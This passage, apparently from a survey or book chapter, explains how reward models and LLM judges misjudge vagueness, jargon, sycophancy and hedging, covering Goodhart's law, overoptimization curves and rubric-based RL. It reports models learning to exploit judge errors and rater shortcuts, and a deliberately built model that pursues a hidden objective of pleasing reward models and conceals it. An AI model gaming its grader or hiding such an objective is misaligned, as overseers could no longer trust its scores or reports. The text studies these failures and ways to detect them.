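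Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied this method to five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They prepared 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real conversations with chatbots, and the sycophancy questions all expressed an opinion. For vagueness they chose questions about research on language processing, because they reasoned that scientific questions call for detail. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce it.

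Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. The majority vote counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those required specialist knowledge. The automated raters were four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, and three LLM judges.

The researchers calculated two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the automated rater prefers the amplified version:

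skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[sᵢ(amplified) > sᵢ(base)]

Here N is the number of pairs, s is the score, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the automated rater and the human majority disagree:

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[sᵢ(amplified) > sᵢ(base)] − 1[people prefer amplified in pair i] |

The target for skew is the skew of the human votes, which is not necessarily 50%, because people may have good reasons to prefer one version. Miscalibration, which here has nothing to do with matching confidence to accuracy, should be zero. A rater that tossed a coin would score about 50% on it.

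### Where reward models and people disagree

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Structure was the exception, at 12.6%. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. So a strong preference for lists doesn't by itself show that a reward model misrepresents people's preferences, although people may like lists more than they benefit from them.

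Reward models and people disagreed about jargon and vagueness more than 50% of the time, roughly the rate that random choices would produce. The reward models were largely indifferent to jargon, choosing the more technical version 47.5% of the time, while people clearly disliked it and chose that version only 20.9% of the time. The reward models wrongly favoured the vaguer version, choosing it about 61% of the time. They also favoured longer answers, choosing them in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.

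Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the presence of each feature with the choices. The average correlation across the five features was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The human average is hard to interpret because it combines people's strong liking for structure with their dislike of jargon and length.

The reward models may have picked up these habits from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the rewritten pairs. In ordinary comparisons, an answer with technical terms may also be more accurate or detailed, whereas the rewritten pairs were meant to hold everything but the jargon constant. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that jargon stood out more once they had isolated it. A reward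 model trained on the ordinary comparisons could not easily separate jargon from expertise.

The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

With 100 pairs, each percentage in these results has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, so "over 50%" could easily be 45%. The human votes are also noisier for some features than for others. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. For length the rate was 71.9%, so the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear majority, compared with the 25% expected from three people tossing coins. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with a majority like that, so the figure for length is weak evidence.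 For vagueness the votes were unanimous on about 57% of pairs, the most of any feature, but these raters had designed the experiment and could probably tell which version was meant to be vague.

The rewriting also fits the method's assumptions less well for vagueness. The instruction for making an answer vaguer asked GPT-4o for a broad overview that "sounds comprehensive", and the one for reversing this asked it to go deeper into the single most relevant aspect. In the example that the paper prints, the specific version is in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague version is a series of labelled points with headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". If that is typical, the vague answers were more structured too, and some of their appeal to the reward models may come from the structure. (The appendix also prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy.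 This is presumably a copying error, since people and reward models would hardly have preferred the structured versions so strongly if both versions had kept their lists.)

### Why vague answers escape punishment

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters are more lenient with vague statements because they are harder to prove wrong, as with the vague answer about the lighthouse. Over many comparisons, specific answers would then lose more points for mistakes than vague ones, and a reward model would learn to penalise vague answers less.

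The experiment did not test this explanation, and one of its results fits it poorly. If the raters behind the training data had been lenient towards vagueness, they should have favoured vague answers more than the three researchers did. Yet the correlation between vagueness and human choice was about the same in both groups. That comparison is rough, because GPT-4o labelled the training answers as vague or specific, and most of them were probably less extreme than the rewritten ones. A reward model could also treat breadth as a sign of thoroughness, which would explain the result even if everyone had checked the facts.

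### Retraining on counterexamples

If the reward models learned these habits from comparisons, other comparisons might correct them. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer and still labeled it the loser, so that the reward model would learn that an answer can have the feature and lose. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons.

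Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, the only two features whose changes are larger than chance could easily explain. It fell by only 3 points for length and rose by 4 or 5 for structure and sycophancy.

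The increases show a weakness of the method. In every new pair, the answer with the added feature loses, so the reward model learns that the feature is bad and gets no examples where it is useful. The reward models already agreed with people about structure, and the training made them favour lists less than people do. The same rewriter, following the same instructions, also produced both the new training pairs and the amplified answers in the test. The retrained models may therefore have learned to recognise vagueness as GPT-4o writes it on request, which may differ from the vagueness of a policy trained to raise its score.

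### Vague answers and hedged answers

A hedge lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing the claim, while vagueness weakens the claim itself. The two are easy to confuse because both make a speaker less likely to be caught out. In the lighthouse example, "probably in 1934" still names a year that can turn out to be wrong, while the vague answer about coastal navigation contains no hedge, so the speaker is just as committed to it.

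A claim can be broad without being vague in this bad sense. All hundred of the model's answers about the lighthouse fell between 1933 and 1936. If the developers have found that such ranges usually contain the truth, "between 1933 and 1936" expresses the model's uncertainty accurately without any hedge. Breadth is a fault when a claim is much broader than the evidence requires and too broad for the reader's purpose.

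The two main experiments test hedging and vagueness largely separately. In Fein and colleagues' test, the hedged answers that lost reward were just as specific as the direct ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for broad statements without detail, and their instructions never mentioned uncertainty. The reward models preferred these vague answers more often than not. If both findings hold for the same reward model, a policy that is 60% sure the answer is 1934 can raise its score either by dropping the "probably" or by dropping the year and writing about coastal navigation. Neither group compared a specific hedged answer with a vague unhedged answer to the same question, so it is unclear which would score higher.

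Preference data often mix honest doubt with evasion. In Anthropic's comparisons, Movva and colleagues found a feature that covers answers that either express uncertainty or deflect the question. It was associated with a win rate 14 points lower. A developer cannot tell from that figure whether the raters disliked honest doubt or evasion. Counting words like "probably" would not settle it, because an evasive answer may contain none.

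## How training enlarges a rater's errors

A reward model that slightly overrates vague answers does no harm until a developer uses its scores to choose between answers. Some of the highest-scoring answers are good, and others have a feature that the rater overrates. Stronger selection, whether by training or by best-of-n sampling, yields more answers of both kinds. Users may end up better or worse off, depending on how much the overrated feature harms them and how easily the model can produce more of it.

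### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true quality plus some noise. Suppose a tired rater scores a hundred answers for how well they hedge, and randomly gives some of them a few points too many. The answer with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also received extra points, which would make its score higher than its true quality. Selecting answers by score still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores.

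In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes answers outside the range where anyone has observed how score relates to quality. If answers with three headings were clearer than answers with none, a reward model may learn that more headings are always better. A policy trained on it could then put a heading above every sentence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

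Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. A historian who writes that a date is uncertain because two surviving records disagree has usually read both records. Having read them, she can give a specific hedge and get the rest of her answer right. A model that learns to write such sentences gets credit from raters without having consulted any records.

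In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. For example, a model might learn that its judge looks for an acknowledgement of uncertainty. It could then add one where it does not weaken the main claim, while still asserting a date that it has good reason to doubt. This differs from the other cases only if the model is in some sense aiming at the judge's approval.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. A heading above every sentence, for example, is an extremal failure. It is also a causal one, because the headings do nothing to organise the writer's thoughts.

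### When selection makes answers worse

A simple model shows when a biased score does more harm than good. Suppose the possible answers to a question differ in their substance, Q, and in one feature of their style, B. The feature might be confidence beyond what the evidence supports, or it might be empty caveats if the score rewards caution. Q and B are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The rater adds b points for each unit of the feature, while each unit costs the reader c:

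score: S = Q + bB

true value: V = Q − cB

The variance of S is 1 + b², and the covariance of V and S is 1 − bc. For normal variables, the expected true value of an answer with score s is therefore

E[V | S = s] = s × (1 − bc) / (1 + b²)

Answers with higher scores are better on average if bc is less than 1 and worse if it is greater than 1. In the second case, a developer would do better to pick an answer at random than to select by score. The size of the rater's bias is therefore not enough to determine whether selecting by score helps. A strong preference for bold type may be harmless because bold type barely makes an answer worse, but a slight preference for confident statements about drug doses could be dangerous.

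To find the effect of best-of-n selection, let m be the expected value of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. For n = 100, m is about 2.51. The average true value of the selected answer is then

m × (1 − bc) / √(1 + b²)

The table gives this value for b = 1, where the rater weights the feature as heavily as substance. Answers picked at random have an average true value of 0.

| Cost to the reader | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
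|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | +1.09 | +1.77 | +2.29 |
| c = 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.89 | +1.15 |
| c = 2 | −1.09 | −1.77 | −2.29 |

In the column for 100 answers, the score rises by 3.55 in every row, half from substance and half from style. With c = 0, the style is noise, so the real improvement is only half of the rise in the score, which is regressional Goodhart. With c = 2, the reader loses more from the style than they gain from the substance, even though the score rises by the same amount.

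In the model above, substance and style vary equally. But as Zhang and colleagues noted about formatting, an AI model in training can change its style much more easily than its content. If the standard deviation of the style feature doubles, both its effect on the score and its harm to the reader double, so bc quadruples. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, selecting the best of 100 was worth +0.89. After the doubling it is worth −1.12, even though neither the rater nor the reader has changed.

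In this model, selection is either good or bad from the start, and more of it only adds to the effect. Real features often behave differently. Some hedging is right, and both too little and too much are bad. Suppose, then, that the average amount of the feature is ideal and that the reader's loss grows with the square of the distance from it:

V = Q − 0.5B²

The rater still scores each answer as Q + B. Compared with a random answer, the best of 10 is now about 0.7 better, the best of 100 about 0.4 better, and the best of 1,000 about 0.1 worse. Moderate selection favors answers with more substance and only slightly too much of the feature, while strong selection favors answers with far too much of it, an effect called extremal Goodhart. Among unselected answers, the score has a correlation of 0.58 with true value, which most developers would find encouraging, but they could not predict the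 later decline from it.

The normal distribution also makes the model milder than some real cases, because very large errors are rare in it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If a few answers get scores that are far too high, strong selection will mostly pick those answers.

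### How true reward rises and falls

Most of what researchers know about the shape of this decline began with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the decline with human raters would have taken a huge number of judgments, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and checked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

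As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described both curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly, from 1.9 at n = 100 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

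The example with the squared cost produces almost the same curve. Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected maximum m is about 1.3 times d, so the gain from substance is roughly proportional to d and the loss from style is roughly proportional to d². One feature that is good in moderation is enough to produce a curve of this shape, though that doesn't prove that Gao's reward models failed for this reason.

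Gao and colleagues interpret their own curves similarly. They prove that if the noise is normal and independent of quality, true reward must keep rising with the score, as it does above for c = 0. Since their curves fall, regressional Goodhart can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart and give answer length as an example. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In other experiments of the same kind, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

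Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the labels barely better than chance. The larger of two policies exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, keeping the policy closer to its starting point without improving the gold score at a given distance from it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

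One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to the proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored much higher than "A sponge" with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 began by calling a pothole "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in. That answer is wrong, but its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

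The gold model can also be wrong, which limits what the experiment can show about hedging. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from its rater. If the rater dislikes warranted doubt or is impressed by technical language, that error is part of the gold score, and a policy that exploits it appears to be improving. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. This mismatch also limits a remedy that follows from their formula, which is to divide the same distance into k rounds and collect fresh comparisons before each. Doing so should raise the final gold score by βd log k, but fresh comparisons from raters who share a bias will contain the same bias.

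These models are now old and small, but the pattern has turned up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

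### Where best-of-n turns harmful

A developer who uses best-of-n needs to know how many answers to generate before the decline begins. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold. (Their method for staying below it is called "hedging", as in hedging a bet, and is unrelated to cautious wording.) They argue that as n increases, average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

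The theorem makes this claim for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases, average quality under best-of-n can do the same. The claim is safer where quality has a single peak, as in the example with the squared cost. Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem allows for scores that never lead to a decline in quality.

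In one experiment, the proxy equalled the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where the ranking was reversed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, always picking the highest-scoring of n answers did noticeably worse, from about n = 50 onwards, than a softer rule that usually favours high scores but sometimes picks a lower one. The softer rule's expected reward was about 10% higher. A developer who checked the proxy on a random sample of answers would have found it correct 19 times out of 20.

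In a second experiment, they trained small proxy models on the labels of a larger reward model, much as Gao and colleagues had done, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between annotators. True reward again rose and then fell in some of these runs, and the method found the peak by comparing proxy scores with true scores for a sample of answers. True scores are easy to get for code that can be checked with tests, but for hedging, someone would have to establish how much doubt each answer should express, and few developers would need the proxy if that were easy.

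### A bias added on purpose

In real training, nobody knows the true quality of every answer, and a judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the score themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one LLM judge grades each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a particular irrelevant feature, the shortcut. The reward is

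biased score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The bonus is substantial, since the researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as success at the task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on this sum and recorded the two parts separately. ("Clean" only means that no bonus is included. The first judge is also a language model and presumably has biases of its own.)

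The experiments covered four shortcuts: particular words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid format. Each was tested on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics. In six of the eight runs, the clean score eventually stagnated or fell while the biased score kept rising.

The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which both the average gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut had passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and used the step that came up most often. The choice made little difference for most runs, but for the format shortcut the onset could lie anywhere between steps 301 and 443.

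To explain why some shortcuts appeared so much earlier than others, they looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking had started, and calculated how the shortcut was related to success at the task:

odds ratio = (odds of the shortcut among successful answers) / (odds of the shortcut among unsuccessful answers)

If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain a blessing, the odds of a blessing are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the shortcut and success are unrelated, and a ratio below 1 means the shortcut is more common in unsuccessful answers.

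| Dataset | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training reinforces whole answers. If a shortcut tends to appear in answers that also do the task well, it becomes more frequent as the model gets better at the task, on top of any increase from the bonus. If it tends to appear in failures, the pressure to do the task well works against the bonus, and the model takes longer to find answers that benefit from the bonus.

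This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Even if odds ratios had no connection with onset, both datasets would show this order one time in 36. The order also does not hold when the datasets are combined, because the shortcut in the run with the highest ratio (1.09) started later than those in two runs with lower ratios. Self-praise was the last shortcut to appear on both datasets, perhaps because the model rarely praised itself at first. Training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs, and the odds ratio does not measure how often a shortcut occurs.

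No hacking appeared in two runs, blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench. The researchers attribute this to how rare these features are, and suspect that the model would have needed many more steps to discover them. They may be right, in which case a score with a large exploitable error can look healthy for an entire training run.

Four of the six shortcuts that the model exploited had an odds ratio below 1, so a negative relation with quality delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Once hacking started, it usually spread quickly, and the share of answers using the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the rigid format, which the untrained model produced in 66% of attempts when the researchers asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other three. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the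 format spread, so the model's ability seems to have limited the spread more than the incentive did.

The damage varied by benchmark and by shortcut. On IFBench, a separate test of following instructions, the original model scored 31.7 and a model trained on the clean score alone reached 33.3. The three models that had learned shortcuts on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3, so training had made them worse. On the health benchmark, clean training raised the original model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The model that had learned self-praise fell to 36.1, but the ones that had learned particular words and blessing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2. For these two, the bias removed most of the benefit of training but did not push scores below the original model's.

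Hedging was not among the biases tested. If the explanation is right, models should easily learn to add blanket hedges wherever a judge rewards them. Models already produce caveats often, they can add one to any answer, and advice to see a doctor probably appears in many good answers to health questions. They should learn to drop hedges just as easily where a judge dislikes them. But this is a guess from six runs with one small model, using a bonus larger than many natural biases. Other experiments bear more directly on what happens when a rubric itself asks for caveats.

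Wang and colleagues also tested whether an LLM agent could find the onset from the training logs. The agent saw the answers and total scores, but not the two parts of each score. The best version's estimate was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined the model's reasoning one step at a time, detected nothing in three of the six runs. A single answer that uses a shortcut often looks fine, and the pattern becomes visible only when early and late answers are compared.

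### Habits and deliberate pursuit

None of these results requires the model to have information about its rater. If answers with blessings get higher rewards, training makes blessings more frequent. But a language model's training data includes a lot of text about how developers train language models. The model could in principle use that information to produce whatever it predicts raters will like, including things for which it has never received a reward.

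Anthropic built a model of this kind in 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, made up 52 biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to Python code with an unusual style of variable names, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a model on invented articles, memos and abstracts that described these biases as facts. They then held back five of the biases and trained the model to exploit the other 47, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model.

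After only reading about the biases, the model exploited them about as often as an ordinary Claude model did. After training on 47 of them, it exploited those much more often, as expected, but it also exploited the five that had never earned it a reward. In another test, the researchers gave it several news articles and a question about one of them. A different article mentioned a newly discovered bias, for example that reward models give higher scores to text formatted as computer code. The model tended to use such formatting in its answer, although the question had nothing to do with it.

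A model that had only learned 47 habits would have had no reason to do either. Marks and colleagues therefore say that their model has the objective of doing what it believes reward models rate highly. By their definition, a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including ones that did not occur in training. This leaves open what happens inside the model and whether it wants anything as a person does.

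The researchers built the model to behave this way, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary training leads to the same result. They supplied the beliefs about reward models, rewarded the model for acting on 47 of them, and trained it to conceal its objective. Real developers do none of this deliberately. The experiment does show that rewarding many particular exploits can produce a general tendency to exploit when the model has a description that connects them. Real training data contain many true descriptions of rater bias, including published studies of how raters respond to hedges and length.

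The training method seems to matter as well. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When they used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers, one exploiting many biases and the other few, the tendency again spread to biases they had left out of the training. The tendency did not spread when they fine-tuned the model only on the answers that exploited many. Perhaps the contrast within each pair helps the model learn what the preferred answers have in common, but they did not test this.

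Whether a model omits hedges out of habit or to win raters' approval affects what a developer can do about it. Suppose a model has learned to leave out "probably" because raters marked it down. If this is a habit, it will probably persist even when a user asks for doubts to be marked, and rewarding hedged answers in training should weaken it. A model that pursues the raters' approval might start hedging as soon as it reads that a new grader rewards caution. The problem would then seem fixed in any test the model recognised as graded, but the model would be hedging based on its beliefs about the grader rather than the evidence for its claims.

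This suggests that the two can be told apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, keeping the user's request the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. The tests with the news articles did this for invented biases, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed how to measure reward-seeking more generally. A version for hedging could ask a model the lighthouse question twice, once after an article claiming that graders punish doubt and once after an article claiming that they reward it. The model would have the same evidence about 1934 both times, so a habit alone shouldn't change how sure it sounds.

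## What models learn from rubrics that ask for caveats, coverage and clear structure

A developer who trains a model on a rubric decides in advance which signs of clarity and caution earn points. A sample rubric in *Auto-Rubric* (2025) calls for headings, numbered steps or bullets, for coverage of all major aspects of the question, and for explicit trade-offs, with pros, cons and risks. It also calls for concise wording and discourages excessive formatting. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of different experts, and its instructions for the linguist mention the difference between hedging that masks uncertainty and appropriate caution. These aims are sensible, but what a model learns from them depends on how the judge applies the criteria and how the developer combines the results.

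### How criteria become a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical formula. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The LLM judge sets g to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it does not:

reward = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of all |w|

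The reward is 1 if the answer does everything it should and nothing it should avoid. Suppose the earlier lighthouse rubric, with two points for the year 1934 and one for uncertainty, also has a criterion worth minus one point for presenting a doubtful date as settled. The plain statement then scores 2/4, or 0.5, and the specific hedge scores 1. A careful judge would give the blanket hedge 0.5 too. A judge that accepts any mention of uncertainty gives it 0.75. If that judge also decides that the caveat keeps the date from being presented as settled, the blanket hedge scores 1.

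The criterion "mentions the uncertainty" is easier to check than "does not overstate", because the judge only has to find one sentence. To check for overstatement, the judge has to compare every claim in the answer with the evidence, which it often doesn't have. Mentioning uncertainty is also easier for the model, since one stock sentence will do, while avoiding overstatement requires getting the strength of every claim right. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being overstated, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of overstating nothing, and an answer with 40 claims has only a 13% chance. But the longer answer is more likely to contain whatever the rubric lists. Writing more therefore helps the model meet criteria that ask it to include something, but makes it harder to meet criteria that apply to every claim. The rubric's weights determine which effect is larger.

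### What a weak judge lets through

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated by language models. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the 16.

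For each subject, the researchers trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training, so a growing gap between them and the training judge's scores indicates that the model was exploiting that judge's errors.

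To measure this, the researchers compared answers from checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Their exploitation rate covers only criteria that the training judge passed at one checkpoint but had not passed at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
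|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credit the model had received. Mahmoud and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because one dissenting panel member is enough to keep a criterion out of the count.

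The rate can rise solely because real improvement is slowing down. Suppose 39 of every 100 new passes are wrong early in training. If the model later gains 39 wrong passes but only 21 correct ones, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Whether exploitation is speeding up or improvement is slowing down, the reward stops being a good guide. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising.

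Results were similar with a different grader on HealthBench, the set of health questions that the CHERRL experiments also used. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

Before training, the weak judge had seemed only slightly worse than the strong one. On a separate set of answers with verdicts from medical experts, its agreement with the experts (measured by macro-F1) was 76.3, compared with 80.2 for the strong judge and 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members. But nobody had optimised those answers against the judge, so the four-point difference was little evidence of how reliable the two would be in training.

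### Three kinds of judge error

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and grouped the explanations into three kinds. They did not analyse hedging separately, so the examples below are invented.

- In partial satisfaction (36.0% of cases), a criterion has several parts and the judge passes an answer that meets only some of them. The rubric might require the answer to say that the date is uncertain and to explain that two records disagree. The answer says that the date is uncertain and stops there.
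- In implicit satisfaction (34.6%), the judge fills in something the answer never says. A criterion might require the statement that a drug probably shortens a cold in adults. The answer says that the drug shortens colds, and the judge passes it as if "probably" were there. About half of these cases involve a main claim that is present without the reason, contrast or qualifier the criterion requires.
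- In imprecise matching (29.4%), the judge accepts something related to what the criterion requires. The rubric might ask for a warning that nobody has established a safe dose in pregnancy. The answer says that medicines affect everyone differently, which is a blanket hedge on roughly the right topic.

The second kind of error lets a model drop a necessary hedge, and the third lets it replace a specific hedge with an empty one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong judge, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from limits of rubric grading in general. They may be right, but one language model wrote all the descriptions and another sorted them, which could make the cases look more alike than they are.

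### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

If exploitation depends on how much better the judge is than the model it grades, developers need better judges every time their models improve. Wang (2026) tested this idea in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using much smaller models and school mathematics. The judge saw each problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer.

When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained against a judge with 3 billion, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while its accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. Rewarding the model for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about 5 points, which shows that the model had room to improve. In one solution that the judge accepted, every step was right except the final sum,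 which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Across twelve combinations of judge and model, judges that were better at separating right from wrong solutions before training ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. It is less clear what determines how soon a judge is fooled. In a comparison planned in advance, the judge that was further ahead of its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the idea that the gap between them determines the speed. But Wang acknowledges that twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality.

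Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak judge on versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes. If the gap between judge and model were the deciding factor, the largest model should have exploited the judge more than the smaller ones did. Like the previous experiment, this one suggests that judge quality matters more than the gap, at least over the ranges tested.

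### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to notice when training stops helping. They show the model the rubric, have it write an answer, and calculate how probable that same answer would have been without the rubric. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

gap = average of [log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer given the question and the rubric)] per token

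The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model starts to write, without being shown the criteria, the way it would if it had them. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so developers could not have used it to tell when to stop.

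The method works because the model is already good at following a rubric it can see. When shown the criteria, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score of the model trained with the weak judge. So rubric training mostly has to teach the model what graders tend to want, since the model can already supply it on request. This probably applies to caveats too.

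But the gap is measured against answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though the researchers found that the trained model's answers had become worse in other ways.

### What a better judge does not fix

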